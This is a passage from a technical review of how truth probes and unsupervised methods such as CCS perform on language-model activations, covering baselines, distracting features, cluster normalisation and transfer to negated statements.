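
Memorising labels doesn't help here, because the probe has to predict each block before it is trained on that block's labels. Random labels take at least 1 bit each to encode on average, however well the probe fits the earlier ones.

The code is also shorter when a probe learns from fewer statements. Suppose two probes reach 95% accuracy with well-calibrated confidence, one after 36 statements and the other after 558, and both guess until then. Sending 1,116 labels takes about 345 bits with the faster probe and 718 with the slower one.

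Voita and Titov's variational code measures effort differently. Alice sends the probe itself and then uses it to send the labels, so a probe with many precise weights costs more. The two codes gave similar results on Hewitt and Liang's task. These are the figures for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real | Code length, random |
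|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. But the random labels took 75% more bits to encode, because the probe needed more data to learn them. Of the ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but none encoded them in fewer bits than the real ones.

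Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that ranking two representations by code length can give different results depending on dataset size. Suppose a probe trained on one representation is 90% accurate from the start but never improves, while a probe trained on another can only guess for the first 1,000 statements and is perfectly accurate afterwards. With 1,116 statements, the code lengths are about 523 and 1,000 bits, so the first representation looks better. With 4,000 statements, they are about 1,876 and 1,000 bits, so the second looks better.

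Code length also sets no standard for success, so it can rank two representations even if neither is good enough to be useful. Whitney and colleagues would first choose a target, then measure how much data a probe needs to reach it or how much excess loss the probe accumulates before reaching it. In the example, only the second representation ever reaches a target of 95% accuracy, so it is the clear choice.

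None of this accounts for wording. If a few words reveal which statements are true, a probe can quickly learn to rely on those words, and the labels will have a short code whether or not the model represents truth.

### What the wording alone predicts

Comparing a probe with a simpler input is an old idea. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies that used the most common class or word vectors without context as baselines. Garg's normalised score, applied to CCS earlier, adds a ceiling to such a floor:

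$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the best score achievable from a restricted input that the tester chooses in advance, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the model's full input. A normalised score of 0 means the probe does no better than the floor, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Garg shows why the ceiling matters, using small models trained to combine the results of several studies, where the ceiling and floor are known exactly. On noisier data, the probe's score (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score went from 0.78 to 0.82. The noisier data contained less information, but the model recovered about the same share of it, so the lower raw score doesn't mean the representation got worse.

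For truth probes, Garg computed the floor from the text of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without any language model. The inputs were the words, pairs of adjacent words and short strings of characters in each statement. Garg trained several kinds of classifier on these, chose one using part of the training data, and scored it once on the test data:

| Statements | Accuracy from wording | 95% interval |
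|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| One number is larger than another | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| One number is smaller than another | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |

Four other datasets scored between 0.53 and 0.56. So a probe's high held-out score on the city statements can't come from simple word patterns. But a number comparison that ends in "larger than fifty-one" is more likely to be true than one that ends in "larger than ninety-one", and a classifier can learn such patterns from the labels. A probe that scores 0.99 on the number comparisons may have learned only these patterns.

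Training on one kind of statement and testing on another makes such patterns less useful. Garg compared the wording classifier with the difference-of-means probes that Marks and Tegmark had published for two sizes of LLaMA-2:

| Training data | Test data | Wording | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number sets | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
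| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

When the training data were the two number sets, which the wording classifier could solve almost perfectly, that classifier was at chance on translations. The probes scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the normalised score is

$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} = \frac{0.48}{0.51} \approx 0.94$$

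The floor's 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.55, so the result would range from 0.95 down to 0.93. This is much better evidence than a high score on the number statements, because the word patterns that are enough to classify those statements don't help with Spanish.

Garg doesn't normalise the last two rows, where the floor is far below chance because the patterns reverse. For example, an ending such as "than fifty-one" makes a "larger than" statement more likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement more likely to be false. Normalising could also mislead by giving the 70B probe a positive score of 0.03 on negated cities, even though it did worse than guessing. The 13B probe's 0.07 on "smaller than" statements is informative without normalising, because a probe that is wrong almost every time has probably learned something about the sizes of the numbers instead of truth. Training on both number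 sets removes most of that cue, which may be why those probes did so well on translations.

### Where a ceiling of 1 falls short

Garg set the ceiling to 1 for the truth datasets because there was no good way to estimate it. Judging an unseen statement about a city takes knowledge that the probe's training statements don't contain. If some test statements are ambiguous or mislabelled, the true ceiling is below 1 and the normalised score is too low. With a ceiling of 0.98, the normalised score of 0.94 would become 0.98.

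Errors in the floor usually have the opposite effect, making the normalised score too high. A better text classifier might find patterns that Garg's missed. If it scored 0.60 on the translations, the normalised score of 0.94 would fall to about 0.93. Garg therefore treats these normalised scores as approximate.

Normalised scores become useless when the floor is close to the ceiling. On the "larger than" statements, a probe with an accuracy of 1.00 would get a normalised score of 1, and a probe with an accuracy of 0.98 would get −1. The raw accuracies are more informative in such cases.

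A high floor also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Garg re-examined probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but predictions from the wording alone were 92% to 98% accurate, because language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes. The model may still represent the attributes, just as it may represent the truth of number comparisons, but those datasets can't show whether it does.

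### The model's own output

To show that activations contain information about truth that the model's answers don't, researchers have to compare the probe with the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. If those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe does, the probe hasn't shown that the activations contain any extra information.

The result can depend on how researchers use the probabilities a model assigns to text. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over fifty labelled questions to get a direction, then chose the answer that scored highest along it. With Gemma-2-2B, this gave 66.5% accuracy on a set of science questions, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer whose text had the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of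 questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy across five models was 72.1% to 81.2% using the direction and 28.7% to 39.5% using text probability.

These gaps may overstate how far activations beat the output, because the direction was learned from fifty labelled examples and the output baseline had none. The baseline also relies on the probability of each answer's text, which depends partly on the answer's length and how common its words are. A stronger baseline shows the model all the answers labelled with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters.

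A fairer comparison gives the output baseline the same labels and measures what activations add to it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) trained error detectors for a Qwen and a Llama model, with and without hidden states:

| Task | Gain in AUROC, Qwen | Gain in AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting identifiers that don't exist | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Detecting wrong multiple-choice answers | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

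The confidence intervals for all four gains lay above zero. The identifier task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, much as wording alone was enough for the number comparisons.

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal in activation probes across 14 models. Most of what these probes detected was therefore available from output confidence, though a sizeable part wasn't.

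### Another model's activations

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting hard questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared such a probe with baselines built from features of the prompt, including a label for the question's broad difficulty. Over all questions, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, and results varied by 3 to 6 points between subsets of the data.

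Another model's activations are a richer baseline because they also contain information about the question, but not about what happens inside the model under study. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. For each model, it trained probes to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations, and the others used activations from the other two models and a text-embedding model.

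On the full test sets, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over another model's. Probes on another model did about as well for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on maths. But pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a probe that had learned to detect when Gemma would succeed would usually be right about Llama too.

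Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a retrained probe could have learned to reverse the other model's result. A model's own activations now had a statistically significant advantage of about 5% in all nine factual comparisons, but they had none in maths.

The factual result suggests that activations contain some information specific to the model's own success, though part of the gap may result from how the questions were selected. If the probe on the other model partly detects that model's success, this signal pushes its prediction in the wrong direction on every selected question. A gap for a single pair of models could therefore come from information specific to either one.

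This baseline means something different for fixed true and false statements. Whether Paris is in France doesn't depend on the model, so a probe that works equally well on two models may only show that both have learned the fact. An untrained network is a more useful comparison because it processes the words without having learned any facts. Voita and Titov did something similar for grammar by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the word layer with random ones. A probe for parts of speech still scored 95.7%, compared with 97.8% for the first layer of the trained model, but encoding the labels took 294,000 bits instead of 192,000. For truth, such a network would give another estimate of how well a probe can score from wording alone.

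## What do unsupervised methods find when another feature is stronger than truth?

K-means split the invented statements about cities and animals by topic because topic varied more than truth. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods make the same mistake with real activations. They added irrelevant features to the prompts, so they knew what else the methods might find.

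They used three models, all far weaker than current ones: T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of it (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The main tasks, taken from the CCS paper, were judging whether movie reviews were positive or negative, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and choosing a text's topic. For each question they built a contrast pair and centred its two halves. They compared CCS, k-means and the top principal component, with an untrained CCS probe as the floor and logistic regression as the ceiling. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

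### Banana and Shed

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a movie review and ended by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, giving both prompts in each contrast pair the same word. They scored each method twice, once on the review's sentiment and once on the added word.

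Without the added words, all the unsupervised methods did well on sentiment with Chinchilla. When the words were added, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. K-means and the top principal component instead recovered the added word with high accuracy. CCS recovered it perfectly with many seeds but not with others.

The second score matters because a perfect Banana detector gets 50% on sentiment, the same as guessing. A tester who computed only sentiment accuracy might conclude that the methods had found nothing, or that the words had erased the sentiment from the activations.

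Logistic regression shows that the representations still contained sentiment information. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked well in all their experiments, but this is weak evidence because they plotted its accuracy on the training examples. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with 30% of the data held out. Logistic regression scored 94% on sentiment, while CCS scored 53% and the top principal component 51%. The two unsupervised methods therefore scored near chance because they picked out a different feature, not because the sentiment information was missing.

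The added word wasn't always the strongest feature. When Chinchilla chose between topics, the right answer was on the top principal component and the added word was on the second, so k-means and principal component analysis still found the right answer. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected by the added words than the other two models, perhaps because of its tuning.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural distraction than ending the text with "Banana". Their prompt described Alice as an expert on movie reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. Stating the opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions.

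Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction these methods found may only track whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the answer at the end of the prompt. This is a simpler explanation than the direction representing Alice's beliefs. The direction may also track which answer is likely to come next, since everyone copies Alice according to the prompt.

The distraction was weaker on Mistral-7B. Logistic regression scored 85% on sentiment, the top component 68%, and CCS 56%. But only a few of the CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion, so most of those that failed to track sentiment did not track her opinion either.

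In another version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave a wrong answer whenever the text was about a company, but it never gave her opinion of the text in question. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other texts. K-means and principal component analysis mostly gave the right answer.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this effect in three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, the examples of Alice's behaviour cut the accuracy of the model's own answers about companies from 96% to 39%, but the top principal component still classified all of these questions correctly, which is encouraging for unsupervised methods. Laurito and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent Alice's implied opinion less clearly.

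### The wording of the prompt

Even ordinary changes in a prompt's wording can affect which feature is strongest. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla to judge answers to TruthfulQA's misleading questions. Adding an instruction to read the questions literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith".

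Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test with Mistral-7B on a different set of claims:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instruction | Instruction plus professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

The instruction raised scores by up to 13 points for methods that didn't use labels but made no difference for those that did. This suggests that it made truth more prominent without making it easier for a supervised probe to detect. A tester who tried only the plain prompt would have overestimated how much of the gap between the methods was unavoidable.

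### Any property can satisfy the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would satisfy the CCS loss, which rewards confident, opposite answers within each pair. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem shows that the loss itself does not guarantee this.

Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let $h(q_i)$ be 1 if question $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with these outputs:

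$$p_i^{\text{yes}} = h(q_i), \qquad p_i^{\text{no}} = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The two outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0. Both parts of the loss are therefore zero:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \big(h(q_i) + 1 - h(q_i) - 1\big)^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\big(h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\big)^2 = 0$$

The probe's answer to the question is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_i^{\text{yes}} + 1 - p_i^{\text{no}}\big) = h(q_i)$$

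so it reports the property $h$ and has a perfect loss. For 1,000 questions there are $2^{1000}$ ways to assign such a property, and the right answers are only one of them.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$ wherever its answer differs from $h$ makes all its answers match $h$ without changing the symmetric version of the loss.

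The theorems don't prove that CCS will find an arbitrary property. They assume a probe can give any output for any activation, but CCS fits a linear probe, which may be unable to produce the outputs that match the property. Even if it can, training may find a different solution.

Restricting probes to be linear offers little protection on a small training set, though. With 2,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, and assuming the activations are in general position, some linear probe can get almost zero loss for any property that differs between questions, for the same reason that a probe can fit random labels. Such a probe would usually fail on new pairs unless the activations encoded the property. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth, and a low loss on new pairs shows only that it has found something consistent.

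### Can a Banana detector have a low loss?

Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that the Banana result was possible because both halves of a pair end in the same word. A probe that only detects "Banana" would output 1 for both halves or 0 for both. Either way, its consistency loss would be 1, the worst possible value, so it would do worse than a probe that always outputs 0.5.

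Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, answered that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer:

| Added word | Answer in the prompt | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 1 |

The outputs within each pair add up to 1, so the loss is zero, and the probe's final answer is 1 for Banana and 0 for Shed. This is the probe from the first theorem. Centring doesn't remove the combination because the combination averages out over the two words, as the third number did in the earlier example about cities and animals.

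But the 1s in the table are in opposite corners, as the colours were in the example with squares and circles. A linear probe can produce this pattern only if the model encodes the combination along a separate direction. Shah suggested that models often do this, even for combinations with no obvious use. Marks found the idea absurd and tried to disprove it.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Marks took the city statements and their negations and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Marks then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B to detect a combination of the name and the word "not", which the model has no apparent reason to compute. These probes, and others for similar combinations, were almost perfect on held-out statements. When Marks centred the negated and plain statements separately, as CCS does with its two answers, a probe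 could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the combination. Marks concluded that Rohin had been right in their disagreement.

The combination was much less prominent than its parts, becoming visible only from about the sixth principal component, while the word "not" appeared on the first and the name on the third. But pairing and centring remove the effects of the added word and the answer, so even a weak combination can become the strongest remaining feature. It is uncertain how common such directions are, because a reader who tried a similar test on another model got at most 75% accuracy, which a linear probe can reach without a separate direction for the combination.

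More centring wouldn't easily solve the problem, because truth has the same structure in these pairs as the Banana probe's output. Whether "the sentiment is positive" is true depends on the combination of the review and the answer word, just as the probe's output depends on the combination of the added word and the answer word, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

The exchange shows that a Banana detector can have a low loss, but not that every trained probe had a low loss. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) had already shown that CCS sometimes has a high loss on held-out pairs after training.

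### Centring each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy, cluster normalisation, which uses clustering to find the distracting feature and then removes it. It has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. One half is true and the other false, so truth should largely cancel, while anything the halves share, such as "Banana", remains.
2. Cluster these averages. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of clusters.
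3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "yes" halves and the "no" halves separately.
4. Fit CCS or principal component analysis to the results as usual.

If $c$ is the cluster that contains pair $i$, the third step for a "yes" half is

$$z_i^{\text{yes}} = \frac{x_i^{\text{yes}} - \mu_c^{\text{yes}}}{\sigma_c^{\text{yes}}}$$

where $\mu_c^{\text{yes}}$ and $\sigma_c^{\text{yes}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the "yes" halves in that cluster.

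In the earlier example, centring all the pairs together left a difference in the third number of 4 for cities and −4 for animals. But within the city cluster, every "yes" half has the same third number, so subtracting the cluster's mean removes it. The same happens for animals, which leaves truth as the largest source of variation among the differences.

The method helped in three of four comparisons on Mistral-7B. The scores are for held-out reviews, which Laurito and colleagues centred in the ordinary way, because a useful probe should work on data that doesn't belong to any of the training clusters:

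| Method | With random words | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| Top component | 51% | 68% |
| Top component, cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 94% | 85% |

Tests on five other models gave broadly similar results, though on Phi-2 the method made results worse in the experiment with Alice's opinion. It made almost no difference when only the wording of the instructions changed, where there were no separate groups of prompts to centre.

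The method depends on the averages containing no information about the right answer, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. Movie reviews could violate this assumption, because both halves of a pair contain the review and their average may well reflect its sentiment. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every half ending in "positive" would be true in one cluster and false in the other, and centring would remove the difference between true and false halves. The gains in the table suggest that this didn't happen much, but a user without labels couldn't easily check.

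Cluster normalisation may also fail to remove a distracting feature that varies smoothly, such as the length of a text, because it forms no clusters. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when they tried the method on maths problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions. The professor named a different number for each problem, so these prompts may not have formed clear groups.

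### Professors, punctuation and tense

Canavan and colleagues' experiments from February 2026 use more realistic distractions and a wider range of methods. For the maths tests they took GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and showed Llama-3.1-8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem. The task was to tell which solution was right. They changed the prompts in one of three ways, always favouring or altering a solution chosen at random:

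| Change to the prompt | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer agrees with one solution | More than 10 points for most methods |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Less than 5 points for most methods |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points for most methods |

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most prominent feature. This is plausible, but they inferred its prominence from the damage instead of measuring it separately. The professor's opinion is also the only one of the three changes that is relevant to the question. In most real texts, a professor's answer is more likely to be right, and nothing in the prompt shows that this professor is guessing.

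The losses also affected methods that don't use activations, so the problem isn't specific to CCS or linear probes. One of these methods, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label some examples, includes those labels in the next prompt, and repeats the process.

### When the prompt asks for a particular feature

Canavan and colleagues also used data that already contained two competing features. Statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact were labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two sets of labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components.

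Comments on news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. So a method doesn't always find the feature that the prompt asks about.

In an extreme case, the prompt doesn't describe the target feature at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing. Searching for the word "sun" would have solved the task, so here again a chance score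 doesn't mean the information was missing.

### Training sets with mostly one answer

A method can also lose truth when nearly all the training examples have the same answer, because centring then removes much of the truth feature. If "yes" is right for a share $\pi$ of the questions and truth has an equally large effect in every pair, centring leaves this fraction of the variance that truth would contribute in a balanced set:

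$$4\pi(1 - \pi)$$

The fraction is 36% when "yes" is right 90% of the time, 4% when it is right 99% of the time, and zero when it is always right.

In Canavan and colleagues' tests, training only on correct maths solutions hurt CCS and principal component analysis, but training only on incorrect ones didn't. The formula can't explain this difference because it gives the same result for mostly correct and mostly incorrect training sets. Wrong solutions range from a small slip to nonsense, so perhaps they leave more variation along the truth direction after centring than correct ones do. Nobody seems to have tested this.

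Even a supervised probe needs some training pairs where one answer word is correct and some where the other is. If the same word is always correct, the labels coincide exactly with the answer words, so centring the pairs leaves no average difference for the probe to learn from.

The researchers' other test of imbalance, separating safe from malicious sequences of ten computer commands, is harder to interpret. To build the dataset, they filtered records from an earlier experiment in which a weaker model sometimes replaced suspicious commands. As a result, 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command from the weaker model, but none of the malicious ones do. A method could therefore score above chance by detecting the weaker model's commands instead of an attack.

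### Questions without a right answer

Finally, a method may give confident answers to questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between.

To measure this, they took the variance of the maths scores $G$ as a share of the total variance in an equal mixture of maths scores and political scores $P$:

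$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

If maths scores are 1 or −1 and all political scores are 0, the result is 100%. If the political scores are also 1 or −1 in equal numbers, the result is 50%. If a method separates maths from politics, with means 2 apart and a variance of 0.1 within each subject, the result is about 5%.

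With Llama-3.1-70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but every method without labels for the mixed data scored below 60% on this measure. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the project, describes two kinds of failure. Some unsupervised methods mainly separated maths from politics. Others treated political claims as ordinary facts, and bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the liberal answers correct.

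The researchers admit that mixing such different texts is unrealistic and makes the first kind of failure more likely. But a real dataset could easily contain a few unanswerable questions, and the CCS loss makes no exception for them because it penalizes unconfident answers to every question.

### Labels from an easier task

A tester who lacks truth labels for hard questions could train a probe on easy ones and hope it works on the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this with labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe also performed poorly. On the PolitiFact statements, it matched political leaning better than factual correctness, and it was overconfident on political claims.

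The choice of training data may be part of the problem, since Garg's text classifier scored 99% on these number statements from their wording alone. But adding other kinds of simple true and false statements made little difference in preliminary tests on the maths problems.

The probe trained on easy labels had one advantage. It never trained on the computer commands, so the balance between safe and malicious sequences couldn't affect it. Its AUROC on the commands was 0.87 with Llama-3.1-70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. CCS reached 0.75 on that smaller model when its training set was balanced.

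Canavan and colleagues also combined the approaches. One method added the CCS loss on hard questions to a supervised loss on easy ones. Others averaged the scores of up to 256 random directions or principal components. These methods either weighted each direction or component by its accuracy on easy questions or flipped those that disagreed with the rest. Using several components makes sense if truth is in the activations but isn't the strongest feature, since it may then lie on a later component. Combining components avoided picking up political leaning instead of truth on the PolitiFact statements, but the same approach failed on the news comments, and no method was reliable across all the tests.

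## Does the distinction found hold for other kinds of true and false statements?

A method can perfectly separate the true and false statements in a dataset by using a feature that happens to coincide with truth in that dataset. For example, a probe or a clustering might detect only whether a city and a country belong together. It would correctly classify "The city of Paris is in France," "The city of Paris is in Australia," and every other statement of this form, including held-out ones. But it would fail on "The city of Paris is not in France," which is false even though Paris and France belong together.

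Training a probe on labels doesn't prevent this mistake, because on the plain statements the labels for truth and association would be identical. To find out which feature a method uses, testers have to apply it to statements where the two labels differ.

Such transfer tests work the same way for probes and clusterings. A probe's weights, a principal component and a pair of k-means centres each provide a rule for scoring a new activation. The tester fixes the rule, including which side counts as true, on one kind of statement, then applies it to another kind without refitting. Neither method has used labels for the new statements, so the probe gains no advantage from memorised labels, although it can still gain one from word patterns common to both kinds. The side that counts as true has to stay fixed because switching it could make a rule that gets every new statement wrong look perfect.

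### The word "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained non-linear probes on plain statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes also worked on topics left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then built similar probes for LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Five of their six probes did worse than guessing. The probes still did poorly when they were also trained on the plain versions of the test statements and several hundred negated statements on another topic.

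CCS failed in a different way. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on statements paired with their negations, its loss fell almost to zero, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. This may be partly because they used some of the model's last layers.

Marks and Tegmark found a similar problem without training a probe. In LLaMA-2-13B, the top principal component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. But for negated city statements, the direction from false to true was opposite to that for plain ones in early layers, at right angles to it in somewhat later layers, and aligned with it later still. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in this model but in the same direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

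Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain these patterns with two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation of a statement from dataset $i$ as

$$x \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's mean. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. For the city statements, $\tau p$ is 1 exactly when the city and the country belong together, so $t_P$ could represent association.

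The formula shows when a difference-of-means probe will transfer. Its direction is $2(t_G + t_P)$ if it trains on plain statements, while the difference between true and false negated statements is $2(t_G - t_P)$. The probe therefore scores true negated statements above false ones by an average of

$$2(t_G + t_P) \cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 4\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right)$$

The probe transfers if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, performs at chance if they are equally long, and mislabels nearly every statement if $t_P$ is much longer. Training the probe on equal numbers of plain and negated statements removes the problem, because $t_P$ then cancels out of the difference between the averages.

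Unsupervised methods can also find $t_P$ instead of $t_G$. If a tester mixes plain and negated statements and centres each kind separately, the top principal component follows the longer of the two directions when they are at right angles. Pairing each statement with its own negation is safer. Both statements have the same association, so subtracting one from the other removes $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. Levinstein and Herrmann's poor CCS results are therefore more surprising, and later researchers did better with such pairs.

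Bürger and colleagues tested the account on six topics, mainly with LLaMA3-8B. As expected from the formula, $t_G$ classified both plain and negated statements well on topics left out of training, while $t_P$ was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. Two principal components explained over 60% of the truth-related variance, but the researchers had first averaged the true and false activations separately in each dataset, which requires labels. So the result doesn't show that an unsupervised method would find these directions.

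### Which methods transfer best?

Labels seem to help less on new kinds of statement than on familiar ones. Bürger and colleagues compared CCS and logistic regression with their own supervised method, TTPD, which uses $t_G$ and adjusts its threshold for negation and its scores for sentence length:

| Method | New topics | Statements joined by "and" or "or" | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 75.1% | 95% |
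| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.2% | 79% |
| CCS | 82.3% | 69.7% | 73% |

Logistic regression was 12 points ahead of CCS on new topics, but only half a point ahead on joined statements, which neither method had trained on. The role-play test used 49 lies and 55 truthful replies that the model had generated itself, for example as an estate agent asked about termites. On this test, the standard deviation between training samples was 8 points for logistic regression and 12 for CCS, so it is uncertain which did better. Some of TTPD's lead may come from its adjustments rather than from a better direction.

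Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests had similar results. Logistic regression, the difference of means and CCS transferred about equally well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. All three scored over 95% on Spanish translations after being fitted only to number comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference of means did worse than the other two.

A 2024 comparison on an online research forum covered more methods and data. It fitted eight supervised and unsupervised methods to each of 18 datasets at ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, giving about 1,500 probes, and tested every probe on every dataset. It ranked the probes by comparing each pair only on datasets that neither had been trained on. The top-ranked probe used the difference of means and was trained on questions about the topics of DBpedia texts. On average, its accuracy was 93% of the best that any probe reached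 on each dataset. Linear discriminant analysis, the corrected version of the difference of means, did better on the dataset it was trained on but worse on others. This makes sense because the correction depends on the spread within each class, which can differ between datasets.

In the middle and later layers, 36% of all the probes reached over 80% of the best accuracy. But the measure doesn't subtract chance, so on a dataset where the best probe is right 62.5% of the time, a coin flip would also reach 80% of the best accuracy. The comparison also used labels to choose the orientation of the unsupervised probes. The datasets fell into three groups that matched the papers they came from, which suggests transfer depended partly on the format of the questions.

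### Every layer of four models

Most of these studies examined one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues instead trained a probe at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks form three groups of increasing difficulty:

| Group | What the model has to check |
|---|---|
| City facts | One fact, one negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" |
| Counting | How many of two or five listed cities are in a country, or how many of six are in each of two countries |
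| Arithmetic | An equation with one, two or three operations |

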